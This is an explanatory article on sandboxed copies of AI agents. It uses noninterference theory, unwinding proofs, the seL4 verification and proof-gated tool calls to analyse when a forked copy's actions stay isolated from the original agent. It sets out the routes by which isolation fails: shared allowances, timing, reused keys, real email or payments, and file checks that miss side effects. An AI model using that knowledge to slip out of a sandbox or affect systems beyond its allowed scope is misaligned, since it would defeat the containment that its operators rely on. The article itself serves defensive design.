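# Sandboxed copies of AI agents: when their actions can be kept from affecting the original

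## What is copied, and why

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop and connects to tools that let it change files, databases and accounts. Some of these changes are hard to undo, so engineers often copy the agent, or the machine it works on, and try actions in the copy while the original keeps working. The original is safe only if nothing that happens in the copy affects it, which depends on what was copied and what the two still share.

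### The parts of an agent

An agent that keeps a small firm's accounts might record invoices in a ledger database, pay them through a payment service, and write to suppliers from a mailbox. It uses a language model, whose *weights* are the numbers produced by training. On their own, the weights only turn input text into output text. They stay fixed while the agent works, so they store nothing from earlier requests.

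*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The program assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command. The program executes any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model returns an answer with no tool call. Codex resends the conversation history with each request, so the server doesn't need to store earlier ones. Anything the accounts agent has learned about an invoice is therefore in its conversation record, or in a file or database it can open.

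Engineers call the software around the model a *harness*. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists tools, memory, permission boundaries and the loop among its parts, along with *sandboxes*, which are confined environments where tools run without free access to the host machine. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* divides an agent more coarsely into a session (the log of everything that happened), a harness (the loop) and a sandbox (where code runs and files change). The log is kept outside the harness, so if a harness crashes, a new one can read the log and resume from the last event with nothing lost. Copying an agent of this kind therefore mostly means copying its log and its environment.

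*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the environment into local state and remote state. Local state is the files and running processes inside the sandbox. Remote state belongs to a service provider, and the agent can read or change it only through requests that the service accepts. The accounts agent's scripts and spreadsheets are local, as is a Python process that holds an open connection to the ledger. The payment service and the mailbox are remote. The ledger could be local or remote; here it is a database that the firm runs itself and can duplicate.

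A sandbox does not have to cover all of this. In Codex, as Bolin notes, it covers only the built-in shell tool, and tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) treat the boundary between agent and environment as a design choice in *Externalization in LLM Agents*. This is one reason two products that both offer to copy an agent can duplicate different things.

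### Four things that go by the name of copy

A *duplicated environment* is a second set of files, processes and perhaps databases, and copying has to account for the connections between them. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Python process with a live database connection. Copying only the process lets its experimental updates reach the shared database, while copying only the database leaves the process working from an outdated description of the tables. A correct copy captures both at the same moment. Files and memory also have to be captured together, because a process restored without its files will act on contents that are no longer there.

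A *duplicated running agent* is a second loop that starts from the original's conversation record. It needs no second set of weights, because both loops can send their requests to the same model service. It may or may not have its own environment. According to Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, a fork branches the conversation history but not the filesystem, so a forked agent's edits are real and visible to any session working in the same directory. An accounts agent forked this way would have its own conversation but would still write to the firm's only ledger. A proposal to add session forking to the Agent Client Protocol (2025), a common interface between agents and the programs people use to work with them, was inspired by that toolkit. A November 2026 revision of the proposal added forking from a chosen point in a session.

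*Another instance of the same model* has less in common with the accounts agent than a duplicated running agent does. Thousands of conversations may run on one set of weights at once, and nearly all of them have nothing to do with the firm. Such an instance has no record of the invoices and no access to the ledger. If an engineer gives it the accounts agent's record and tools, however, it becomes a duplicated running agent, so the engineer can learn little from the shared product name.

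The last kind is a *simulation* of the environment, in which no real command runs. It can be ordinary software that replays recorded replies from a payment service, or a second model, usually called a world model, that predicts what the environment would return. *False Prophets* (2026) describes a world model that predicts a computer terminal's output from the agent's command and the preceding history. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a single language model that simulates seven kinds of environment, including terminals, websites and Android phones.

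In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026), the instructions to the simulating model begin "You are the environment". The model looks up rules and examples reconstructed from records of the real environment, then replies in the real format, including any errors the real environment would return. When the true reply would contain existing material that the model has no access to, it generates something plausible and records the uncertainty. For example, a simulated ledger could return believable invoices that the firm never received.

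A simulated payment moves no money, provided that the simulator's own tools do not reach the live systems, but the simulated result may be wrong. The simulation can also affect the original agent if the original is the one consulting it. In the set-up used in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026), simulated and real observations go into the same record, and the agent chooses its next real action from that record. The simulator therefore changes what the agent does, even though it leaves the environment alone.

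### Why engineers make copies

A language model often does the same task differently on each attempt, so it is useful to run several attempts and keep the best. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes the two usual forms. In best-of-N sampling, N clones of one starting environment each host a separate attempt, and the harness keeps the one with the best test results. In tree search, the agent takes a step, looks at the result, and may return to any earlier point to try something else. Training by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to how well its attempts score, also needs copies. Each training step uses tens to low hundreds of sandboxes, all starting from an identical state.

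In tasks made only of text, a program could easily return to an earlier state by cutting the end off the prompt. But deleting a file or installing a package changes the disk, and editing the prompt can't undo that. Copying whole environments used to be slow. Dong and colleagues measured between about 0.4 and 1.1 seconds for each save or restore in two existing sandbox systems. Their own system records only what changed since the last save. It saves in about 11 milliseconds, while the agent is waiting for the model anyway, and restores an earlier state in about 2 milliseconds. That is fast enough for an agent to save its state after nearly every action.

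Another use is testing an action before taking it. Ang and colleagues contrast a tax agent that reads financial statements and estimates last quarter's revenue with one that also corrects the records and files the return. A mistake by the first agent is a wrong answer, but the second submits a legally binding document, so a rehearsal is very useful. In *MCP-Cosmos* (2026), a planner tries out a series of tool calls in a simulated environment, revises the plan based on the simulated replies, and only then runs the chosen sequence for real.

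Whether agents use a rehearsal well is less clear. Qian and colleagues gave nine models, from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families, the option of simulating an action before committing to it. Some did so in fewer than 1% of cases. On the game, navigation and robot tasks, the simulator was an exact clone of the environment, yet most models did worse on average with it than without it. The GPT-5 models were the exception. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these results are weak evidence about agents at the end of 2026. But they show that an accurate copy doesn't help an agent that consults it at the wrong moment or misreads the result.

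A third use of copies is to recover from failures. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey of enterprises in which 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's action and 42% reported lost revenue from agent failures. Restoring a saved state avoids repairing the damage by hand, which takes further tool calls and is impossible if the data are gone. It also lets an agent learn from a failure and then undo it. In a test by Guo and colleagues on a Mario platform game, an agent that could retry from saved points scored 15 times as much as one that could not. Unlike the other two uses, recovery overwrites the original on purpose, whereas a trial in a copy should leave the original unchanged.

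### Checkpoint, fork, restore, discard, commit

Five operations recur under varying names. A *checkpoint* records the state of a run for later use. A *fork* starts a second run from a checkpoint and keeps the first run. A *restore*, or rollback, returns a run to an earlier checkpoint. *Discarding* a copy deletes it and its changes. *Committing*, or merging, a copy applies its changes to the original.

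Wu and colleagues examined 12 systems and found three main scopes for a checkpoint: the conversation and the progress of the workflow; the files in a project folder; or the whole machine, including its memory and running processes. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user can restore the files, the conversation or both, but none of these options undoes changes that shell commands made to files. Wu and colleagues use K for the set of components that a checkpoint covers. After a restore at time t, everything in K returns to its saved state. Components outside K are in whatever state they have since reached or restarted in, and the outside world remains as it is at t. Even if K includes every part of the agent system, a restore does not reverse changes to the payment provider's records.

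*When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent buying one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, obtains approval for one purchase and authorises payment to supplier R. It then restores the checkpoint to look at supplier L. The restored workspace contains neither the approval nor the payment, so the agent may ask for approval again or also buy from L, even though both of its earlier requests still stand.

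The experiments in *ACRFence* (2026) found that language-model agents restored to a saved state make different tool calls from the ones they made the first time. A forked agent likewise shares the original's past but makes its own decisions, so nobody can predict its actions by watching the original.

Systems also differ in what happens to the original during a fork. In *Fork, Explore, Commit*, Wang and Zheng (2026) make the original read-only while the copies run, so it can't make changes that conflict with theirs. The system accepts the first copy to commit and invalidates the others. Guo and colleagues let the original continue independently. Freezing the original suits a programmer who is waiting for one of three bug fixes to pass its tests, but not a firm that needs its agent to keep handling invoices due that day.

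### The accounts agent, forked

Suppose the firm's ledger stores one total for each invoice, and the accountant wants the net amount and the tax in separate columns. The change might break the payment script, so an engineer tests it on a copy first. The engineer takes a checkpoint and forks the agent, with its conversation record, its files, its Python process and a duplicate of the ledger. The copy splits the column, reruns last month's reports and looks for errors, while the original keeps paying invoices and answering suppliers. The engineer discards the copy if the change fails, or commits the change to the live ledger if it works, though that ledger has gained new entries since the checkpoint.

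The firm cannot duplicate the payment service or the mailbox, which belong to other companies. Yet the copy begins with a record in which its job is to pay invoices. Guo and colleagues deny the forked sandbox access to such services unless the service can keep separate branches of its own state. Ang and colleagues suggest replacing the service with replayed replies or a world model.

Consider two continuations from the moment of the fork, with the same invoices and letters arriving in both. The copy exists in both, but it carries out its trial in one and takes no action in the other. The question is under what conditions the original makes the same payments, writes the same ledger entries and sends the same messages in both. Computer scientists call this property noninterference. The comparison leaves out the brief pause that some systems impose on the original while they save its state,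 because it occurs in both continuations. It also leaves out an authorised commit, which is meant to change the original.

Whether a copy interferes with the original does not depend on whether its actions are good. Deleting every row of its own ledger would be a mistake, but it would not affect the original. If the copy correctly pays an overdue invoice through the real payment service, however, it has interfered, because the original will now either find the invoice settled or pay it again.

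Secrecy is also a separate issue. Ang and colleagues distinguish state safety, which branching protects, from data safety, which concerns where information may travel. In one example, an agent asks for a department's total travel expenses, then for the same total without one employee. The difference reveals that employee's expenses without any change to the database. Likewise, the copy of the accounts agent could read every salary in its duplicate ledger without affecting the original's behaviour. A secret can affect that behaviour when the copy can act with it. For example, a payment key in the copied files gives access to the same account as the original's key.

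## What it means for the original to be unaffected

The comparison between the two continuations can be made exact with a definition that goes back to Goguen and Meseguer's *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), which dealt with people's rights to read, add, modify or delete information on computers. Purdue University's lecture notes *Noninterference* state the definition for two groups of users. The first group does not interfere with the second if, whatever commands anyone enters, the second group sees exactly what it would have seen if the first had entered none. Here the copy is the first group and the original is the second.

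### Deleting the copy's actions

Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, writes the definition for a simple machine that is always in some state. An agent submits an action, and the machine returns an output and may move to a new state. With only two agents, a copy and an original, the condition is:

output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α)), a)

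- s₀ is the state of the whole system just after the fork.
- α is any sequence of actions that the two agents might take, in order.
- run(s₀, α) is the state that the system reaches from s₀ after those actions.
- purge(α) is the same sequence without the copy's actions. The original's actions stay, in the same order.
- a is the original's next action, and output(s, a) is the reply to it when the system is in state s.

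The equation must hold for every α and every a. An engineer could compare the whole list of replies the original has received, instead of only the latest one, but Rushby notes that such variations are equivalent.

The formula is about the replies the original receives, but the firm cares about the payments the original makes. If the original always responds to the same record in the same way, the same replies lead to the same payments. Just after the fork, the original has the same record in both continuations, so it takes the same first action. By the formula, it gets the same reply, which goes into the record, so it takes the same second action, and so on for as long as it runs.

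To delete the copy's actions, an engineer has to know which ones they are. If both agents use one payment account, the engineer can't tell from the payment service's records which agent made a payment, because both appear as the same customer. A scheduled job that runs in the copy also counts as the copy's action, even if someone set it up before the fork.

The engineer must also decide how much of the world belongs to the system. Suppose the copy emails a supplier, and the supplier then writes to the original. If the supplier is outside the system, its message counts as an input, so deleting the copy's email leaves the message in place. The two runs match even though the copy caused the message. Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, faced the same problem in studying how Google chooses advertisements. Google might pass information about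 a visitor to an advertiser, whose response then changes what Google shows. Google alone could satisfy noninterference while Google and its advertisers together did not, so the researchers treated Google and its advertisers as one composite system. For the accounts agent, the supplier and the payment service belong inside the boundary. Rushby points out that noninterference forbids influence through any intermediary, so it then rules out influence through them too.

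### A shared allowance of one call

Suppose the firm pays for an exchange-rate service, and its plan allows one more call today. The copy and the original share the plan, but neither can read the other's files or messages. In this example, the state of the system is just n, the number of calls left, which starts at 1. If n is 1, a call returns a rate and lowers n to 0; if n is 0, it returns a refusal.

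Let α be one call by the copy, and let a be a call by the original. After α the number is 0, so the left side of the formula is a refusal. Purging α leaves an empty sequence, so the number is still 1 and the right side is a rate. The sides differ, so the copy has interfered. The original can't convert an invoice in euros and may pay it late, even though no data passed between the agents and no file changed.

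Giving each agent its own allowance removes the interference, because the copy's calls then count only against its own allowance. Raising the shared allowance only makes the interference harder to notice. Suppose the shared allowance is N calls, of which the original has made i and the copy has made j. The original's next call fails if i + j ≥ N, whereas without the copy it would fail only if i ≥ N. The copy therefore changes the result of that call exactly when i < N ≤ i + j. If N is 1,000 and the original has made 600 calls, the copy can make 399 calls without affecting the original's next call, but a 400th would make that call fail.

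### Allowing for chance

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the original may behave differently in two runs even if the copy does nothing in either. Comparing individual outputs would therefore suggest interference where there was none. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) compares probabilities instead. Its calculus is a small programming language in which a program can prompt a model, fork the conversation and run code that the model writes. In this setting, noninterference means that each possible result has the same probability whether or not the copy acts. If the accounts agent would pay an ambiguous invoice in 70% of runs and query it in 30% when the copy does nothing, those figures must stay the same when the copy acts. A copy that raised the share of queries to 95% would have affected the original, even though both responses would still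 be possible.

Garby and colleagues give a computer-checked proof of their theorem for a slightly weaker property, which lets a secret or untrusted input affect whether the program finishes, but nothing else. They also show that, on a standard measure of distance, the gap between the two sets of probabilities is at most the average of the two chances of not finishing. If the program fails to finish in 2% of runs in one case and 10% in the other, the gap is at most 6 percentage points.

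Most guarantees about secrets include this exception, since one bit of information about a secret may not matter much. The exception doesn't suit the accounts agent, because a copy that crashes the original has affected it. The original's chance of finishing therefore has to be the same as well.

### Keeping influence out of the original

Noninterference usually serves to protect secrets, as on a military computer. The deleted commands belong to users who have access to secret files, and the observers are users who do not. If the observers see the same thing whether or not the commands are deleted, they have learned nothing about what the other users did. The same formula applies to a copy and an original, but the firm's aim is to protect the observer, which is the original, from the effects of the copy's actions.

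Security researchers call these two aims integrity and confidentiality. *SPA* (2026), which concerns agents that persist between requests, uses a classic model for each. For confidentiality, it uses the Bell–LaPadula model, which forbids sensitive data from reaching anyone unauthorized to receive them. For integrity, it uses the Biba model, which forbids untrusted data from influencing actions that require trusted inputs. In the calculus of Garby and colleagues, one theorem can serve both aims, because a label can mark a value as either secret or untrusted. A value marked untrusted can influence only results that carry the same mark.

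What the copy may do depends on the aim. If the ledger contains secrets, a confidentiality policy may keep the copy from reading it. An integrity policy lets the copy read the ledger but not write to it, which is one-way isolation. *Proof of Separability* (Rushby, 1982) describes a stricter arrangement, in which every user of a shared machine sees only behaviour that a private machine could have produced. Under that rule, the copy could not see the original's new entries either. That is more isolation than the firm needs if it wants to try a change on today's invoices.

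### Copies that only read, and copies that slow the original

A copy can interfere with the original by reading if the read has side effects. Reading a duplicate of the ledger does not affect the original. In a live mailbox, opening a message may mark it as read, and if the original handles only unread messages, it will skip that one. Reading a live database can lock a table and delay the original's update, and reading through a paid service may use up a shared allowance. The definition covers all of these cases because purging deletes the copy's reads as well as its writes.

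Suppose the copy runs a large report, and a query by the original takes 40 seconds instead of 5 because the two share a machine. In Rushby's model an output has no duration, so a slow reply and a fast reply with the same content are the same output. But if the original gives up after 30 seconds, it receives an error when the copy runs the report and a result otherwise. After the error, it may send a payment twice. The copy has interfered, and an engineer can detect this only by including the clock in the description of the system.

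McLean's *Security Models and Information Flow* offers a similar choice for a probabilistic model. The model excludes influence through timing if its variables include the computing resources a user can see in use, as well as the stored values. It seems more sensible to count a delay as interference only if it changes what the original does or makes a payment miss its due date. Under a stricter rule that counted every delay, almost any copy on a shared machine would fail. The firm would not care about a query that took two seconds longer but led to the same payment on the same day.

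### The same choice without any influence

Two agents with the same weights and the same record will often do the same thing, even when neither can affect the other. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026), six language models played a game in which an opponent can exploit predictable choices. Each decision began in a fresh conversation. One of the models, Gemma 4, answered each version of the prompt 40 times. When it reasoned before answering in one of the roles, with a prize at either of its two higher settings, it made the same choice all 40 times in 65 of 72 versions.

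Forecasts show a similar pattern. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that the errors of agents run independently had a correlation of 0.68 when the agents used the same model and 0.40 when they used different models. With a correlation of 0.68, ten agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

Suppose the copy and the original both receive an invoice from an unfamiliar supplier, and both put it on hold. If the engineer deletes the copy's action, the original still puts the invoice on hold, so the copy is not interfering with the original. Their logs match because they share the same weights and record.

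McLean made the same distinction in 1990 with a computer that records every change in a secret audit file before writing it to the public file. The audit file at one moment then predicts the public file at the next but does not cause its value, because both values come from the user who made the change. McLean concluded that a breach of security requires a causal dependency as well as a statistical one.

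An engineer can tell them apart by changing the copy's action and checking whether the original's behaviour changes. The change must come from outside, through what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* calls an "appropriately exogenous causal process", which need not involve a human being. If the engineer edits instructions that both agents share, both may decide differently, and the result doesn't show whether one influenced the other. The engineer should let both agents reach the invoice and then replace the copy's command with another, such as paying it or doing nothing. If the original holds the invoice in every case, the agreement was only a correlation. In the allowance example, by contrast, the original gets a rate instead of a refusal when the copy's call is removed.

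Tschantz and colleagues proved that interference, in the probabilistic sense, is equivalent to causal effect as the computer scientist Judea Pearl defines it. In his definition, X has an effect on Y, with Z held fixed, if setting X to different values can give Y different probability distributions. The copy therefore interferes if and only if its actions have an effect on the replies that the original receives, for some fixed choice of the original's own actions.

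Correlation is useful in a rehearsal because the copy's choice is evidence of what the original would do. It can also be harmful, for example if both agents accept the same forged invoice. Stronger isolation would not prevent this, because each agent would make the mistake on its own.

### Why one run cannot settle the question

Suppose an engineer has a complete log of one run in which the copy was active and the service refused the original's call. The log does not show whether the service would have refused the call if the copy had been inactive.

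In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) call the record of one execution a trace, and a requirement on the whole set of a system's traces a *hyperproperty*. Noninterference is a hyperproperty because whether one trace is acceptable depends on whether the system also has another trace, without the deleted actions, in which the observer sees the same events. Another example is an average response time of under one second over all executions, since whether one slow reply is acceptable depends on how fast the others are. Some requirements instead apply to each trace separately, such as a rule that a program may not write to the network after it has read a file.

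A program that tracks every step of a run can still miss a leak if it looks at that run alone. Garby and colleagues give an example from CaMeL, a defence that labels data by source. A flag starts as true, and a later step may set it to false, depending on a secret bank balance. CaMeL marks the flag as secret only if the run executes that step. If the run skips the step, the flag keeps its public label, even though its value reveals something about the balance. The log of executed steps does not contain this information, because it comes from a step that did not happen.

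An engineer can refute noninterference in a deterministic system with two finite runs, one with the copy's actions and one without, if the original receives different replies. Confirming noninterference is much harder. Tschantz and colleagues proved that when an analyst can send inputs and observe outputs but cannot look inside the system or reset it, any method that ever declares a system free of interference will be wrong about some system. However many inputs the analyst tries, a different system could have given the same outputs and still react to an input that nobody tried. For example, a tester who makes only 50 calls from each agent cannot distinguish the shared allowance of 1,000 calls from two separate allowances.

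The proof also covers the opposite verdict, because an analyst who sees two different outputs cannot be sure that both runs began in the same state. An engineer with a checkpoint has an advantage over the analyst, because they can restart the parts of the sandbox it covers from the same state as often as necessary. They cannot reset the payment service, which the checkpoint does not cover.

Tests can still provide strong evidence of interference. Tschantz and colleagues recommend a randomised experiment in which the engineer starts many runs from one checkpoint, randomly chooses the runs in which the copy will act, and otherwise treats all the runs alike. Suppose the original's call fails in all ten runs with an active copy and in none of the ten with an idle one. If the copy made no difference, the chance of all ten failures falling in the active group would be 1 in 184,756, because there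 are that many ways to divide twenty runs into two groups of ten. This method, called a permutation test, requires no knowledge of how the system works inside.

If 300 test runs with an active copy produce no failures, the failure rate is unlikely to be much above 1%. This estimate applies only to the kinds of action the copy took in those runs, and an agent may do something new in the next one. Covering every possible action requires a proof based on the system's design. Goguen and Meseguer showed in 1984 how to build such a proof from conditions on single steps.

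### Checking only the protected files

A simpler requirement is that the copy must not change any file on a protected list. A program can check this during a single run and block a forbidden write before it happens. Clarkson and Schneider accordingly treat access control as a property of individual traces.

But this requirement misses much of what can go wrong. The exchange-rate service keeps the count of calls on its own computers, so the count is not on the firm's list. A copy can delay the original past its timeout without writing to any file. If the copy pays a supplier through the live payment service, the money is gone even though every protected file stays the same. The engineer can also miss a problem by comparing the files only at the end. If the copy changes a price list and later restores the old version, the comparison finds no difference, though the original may have read the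 wrong prices in the meantime.

The file check can also raise a false alarm. If the copy adds a line to a protected log that the original never reads, it has broken the rule without affecting anything the original does. The firm may have other reasons to prevent changes to the log, but those reasons are unrelated to noninterference.

Rushby criticises security definitions based on access control for a related reason. These definitions describe a mechanism, so they give no guidance where the mechanism is inadequate. Researchers found that two of the Bell–LaPadula model's rules for changing permissions allowed insecure flows of information. The model protected the files but not the permission table itself. Rushby proves that access rules can still guarantee noninterference if the system enforces them correctly and they cover every stored value that can affect the original's replies. For the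 accounts agent, that includes counters, locks and permission tables as well as files.

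## Conditions under which isolation can be proved

An engineer can't test every order in which the copy and the original might act, so confirming noninterference takes a proof. In *Unwinding and Inference Control*, Goguen and Meseguer (1984) found a simple condition that holds exactly when a system is secure, and called the technique unwinding. Rushby proved a version in which the condition has three parts, each concerning a single step of the system.

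### Three conditions on a single step

The state of the whole system can be divided into three parts. The letter s now stands for the original's own state only, which for the accounts agent means its conversation record, its files and processes, and the live ledger. The copy's own state is c, which includes the duplicate ledger. Everything else is the environment, e, which consists of the payment service, the mailbox, the suppliers, and the machines that both agents run on. The notation v(e) stands for the part of e that the original can observe, such as the firm's bank balance or the letters in its mailbox.

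Together, s and v(e) make up the original's view of the system. The copy does not interfere with the original if:

- (A) no step of the copy changes s or v(e);
- (B) every other step changes s and v(e) in a way that depends only on s and v(e); and
- (C) the reply to each of the original's actions depends only on s and v(e).

The other steps in B include the original's own actions and anything that happens outside, such as a customer's payment. Two states of the whole system can look the same to the original but differ somewhere it cannot see. B requires that they still look the same to it after the same step happens in both.

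### The proof by induction

Let x and y be states of the whole system, and write x ~ y if the original's view is the same in both. The claim is that, for any sequence of steps α,

if x ~ y, then run(x, α) ~ run(y, purge(α))

where purge, as before, deletes the copy's actions. An empty sequence changes nothing, so the claim holds for it. Now suppose that the claim holds for every sequence of n steps, and put one more step at the front.

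- If the new step belongs to the copy, purging deletes it, so it happens only in the run from x. By A, it leaves the original's view alone, and the state after it still looks like y.
- If the new step belongs to anyone else, it happens in both runs. Since x and y look the same, B ensures that the two states after the step look the same too.

Either way, both runs are now in states that look the same, with n steps remaining. The claim already holds for n steps, so by induction it holds for sequences of every length. If both runs start at the moment of the fork, they end with the same view, and by C the original's next action gets the same reply in both, as the noninterference equation requires.

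Suppose the firm has 10,000 euros in the bank at the fork, and five steps follow.

| Step | Balance if the copy acts | Balance if the copy is idle |
|---|---|---|
| The copy splits a column in its duplicate ledger | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| The original pays an invoice of 400 | 9,600 | 9,600 |
| The copy marks 30 invoices as paid in its duplicate | 9,600 | 9,600 |
| A customer pays the firm 1,000 | 10,600 | 10,600 |
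| The original asks for the balance | 10,600 | 10,600 |

The copy's two steps change only the duplicate ledger, as A requires. The original's payment lowers the balance by 400 and the customer's payment raises it by 1,000, whatever the duplicate ledger contains, as B requires. The balance in the last reply is part of the original's view, as C requires. An engineer who has checked these kinds of step once does not have to check them again if their order changes or the run has a million steps.

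### Why B is the demanding condition

Suppose the copy can send real email, and it asks a supplier to double an order. Sending the email doesn't change s. The original can't see the supplier's inbox, so v(e) doesn't change either, and A appears to hold. Hours after the copy's last action, the supplier reads the email and invoices the original for twice the usual amount. B applies to this step because the supplier takes it, but B fails because what arrives in the original's mailbox depends on the supplier's inbox, which is in neither s nor v(e).

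The engineer could try to satisfy B by counting the supplier's inbox as part of v(e), although the original can't open it. The supplier's reply then depends only on v(e), but the copy's email changes v(e) and so violates A. The proof fails either way, which is correct because the copy did interfere. To satisfy B, an engineer has to keep enlarging v(e) until it includes everything that could ever affect the original, through any number of outsiders, and under A the copy must not change any of it.

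The simplest choice is to put all of e into v(e). B then requires only that nobody else's step depends on the copy's private state, and A requires the copy to change nothing outside itself. The copy therefore cannot send a real email or make a real payment.

Isolation can sometimes be proved even when both agents deal with the same outsider. Rushby considers a go-between that one party can influence and that can influence another, although the first party must not affect the second. He argues that this makes sense only if the go-between consists of two isolated parts. A payment provider that offers a test account might be an example, if nothing done in the test account can affect the live one. The firm would then rely on a separation inside the provider's computers, which it cannot inspect.

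A proof can also fail when the copy does not interfere. If v(e) includes the protected log that the original never reads, a copy that writes to the log violates A, and removing the log from v(e) repairs the proof. Rushby proves that a suitable view exists for every system that has noninterference. In his construction, two states look alike if no later sequence of actions could give the original different replies. But comparing the replies for every sequence would already show whether the copy interferes, so in practice an engineer has to find the right view by understanding the system.

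### Five conditions for a copied agent

To apply A and B to a real sandbox, an engineer has to identify the routes by which a step of the copy could affect the original's view, immediately or later. For a copied agent, these routes suggest five conditions. No published theorem states these conditions. They are a working way to group the requirements of A and B, and someone else might group them differently.

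1. Separate state. The copy has its own files, processes and databases, so its ordinary writes change c and nothing else. If a forked accounts agent still has the live ledger open, its first write violates A.
2. Mediated exits. Every action that could leave the copy passes through a check that the copy cannot bypass or alter. The firm can't control what a supplier does with an email, so the check has to stop the email if B is to hold the next morning.
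3. No reused permissions or secrets. A service that receives the same key from both agents treats them as one customer. Even a harmless-looking login by the copy may end the original's session, and an outsider who learns a password from the copy can use it on the live account weeks later.
4. No influence through shared machinery. The processor, the disk and the model server all belong to e. If the original's query succeeds on a quiet machine and times out on a busy one, B fails when the engineer leaves the machine's load out of v(e), and A fails when the engineer includes it.
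5. Controlled return of results. Engineers make copies in order to learn something from them, so A needs an exception for an authorised commit. The condition is that nothing else comes back, either with the commit or by another path.

These routes are meant to cover everything a copy can do: write inside its sandbox, send something out, act under a borrowed identity, use up or slow down shared resources, or return a result. An engineer still has to check that a particular system has no other route.

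Rushby's report is mainly about the theory behind exceptions like the one for commits. One of his examples is a controller that encrypts messages before they go out onto a network. The message body arrives in plain text and may reach the network side only through the encryption device. Ordinary noninterference would forbid even that, so Rushby adopts a weaker definition from Haigh and Young, in which purging deletes an action only if the approved go-between does not act after it. If the engineer is the go-between, only what the copy did before the last commit may affect the original.

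This definition does not limit what a commit may contain. Rushby treats what the go-between should do as a separate problem. Such a proof can therefore show that results reach the original only through the engineer, but not that the changes the engineer approves are harmless.

### Keeping two programs apart on one computer

The table above has five steps, but an operating system has thousands of lines of code, and a mistake in any of them could violate A or B. Researchers therefore have a computer check the proof. One of the most thorough examples is the proof for seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls which memory each program may use and when it runs). Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that its C code does what its specification describes, which took about 25 person-years.

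The proof about information flow followed in 2013, in *seL4* by Murray, Matichuk and colleagues. They divided a computer into partitions and proved that programs in one can learn about another only where the kernel's configuration permits it. The result covers all 8,830 lines of the kernel's C code. They proved it first for the kernel's much simpler specification, then used the earlier result to transfer the proof to the code, which they estimate saved about nine-tenths of the work.

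In one of the paper's examples, which resembles a copy and its original, programs in partition 2 may read a page of partition 1's memory but may not write to it. An earlier theorem about the kernel's integrity ensures that nothing in partition 1 changes while partition 2 is running, even when partition 2 calls the kernel. This is condition A, and it gives one-way isolation. The paper's own step condition resembles B. After each step, a partition's contents may depend only on its previous contents, the scheduler's state, and the contents of the running partition if the configuration lets that partition send information there.

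They proved a form of nonleakage, which von Oheimb introduced in *Information Flow Control Revisited* and which is close to the purge definition but not the same. It hides what a partition contains and does, but not the fact that it had a turn. The kernel gives the partitions turns of fixed length in a fixed order, so the timing of each turn is predictable and doesn't depend on what the partitions do. This suits a copy and an original well, because an idle copy keeps its turns and so gives the original no extra time.

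The theorem holds only for certain configurations. Devices may not access memory directly, and the timer must be the only source of interrupts, so programs have to check their devices repeatedly. No program may destroy a channel between partitions, because the partitions at both ends could detect the change. Murray and colleagues also assumed that the system has a single processor and that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and start-up code are correct.

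The paper leaves timing out of its theorem and describes one way in which timing matters. If a program calls the kernel just before its turn ends, the kernel may finish the call before switching partitions, so the next partition starts late. A copy could therefore delay the original even on a machine that satisfies every assumption of the theorem.

Later work has removed some of these assumptions. Heiser (2026) explains that the compiler was a concern because it is a large program, probably with bugs, and may interpret C differently from the proof. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* reports proofs that the compiled kernel matches its C code on ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V processors. In 2026, the firm Proofcraft finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm, the last of the kernel's security proofs for that architecture, according to *seL4 security proofs now complete on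 AArch64*. The proofs still don't cover the start-up code, debugging interfaces or the hardware that controls devices' access to memory, according to seL4's *Verified Configurations*.

A partition can hold an entire Linux system, so the copy of the accounts agent could run in one with its shell and its Python process. The theorem would then support the claim that the copy's state is separate from the original's. Of the machinery they share, it would cover only the memory inside the kernel. The copy could still pay a supplier, because the payment service is on another company's computers, which the theorem does not cover.

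### Putting the agent behind a gate

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) includes the outside world in its model. It describes a system for agents that buy and book things on someone's behalf. The parties first agree on a formal contract, such as a travel budget of at most 2,000 euros. With every tool call, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the call keeps to the contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the tool only if the proof is correct. The definitions and proofs behind the system are available in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check.

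To make the guarantee hold for every agent, including a hostile one, Ciliberto and colleagues need an assumption they label A7. Under A7, the agent acts on the system only through calls that the Airlock has selected. Nothing else it does can change the world, the contract's records or a tool that is already running. How those things develop also must not depend on what the agent is computing. These two requirements correspond to conditions A and B, where v(e) includes the whole relevant world.

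A lemma establishes that anything that can happen while a tool runs alongside an agent could also happen with none of the agent's processes running. A developer can therefore study each tool once, with no agent present, and apply the result to all agents. The lemma also applies to a copy, so if the Airlock grants none of the copy's requests, the copy adds nothing to what can happen to the original.

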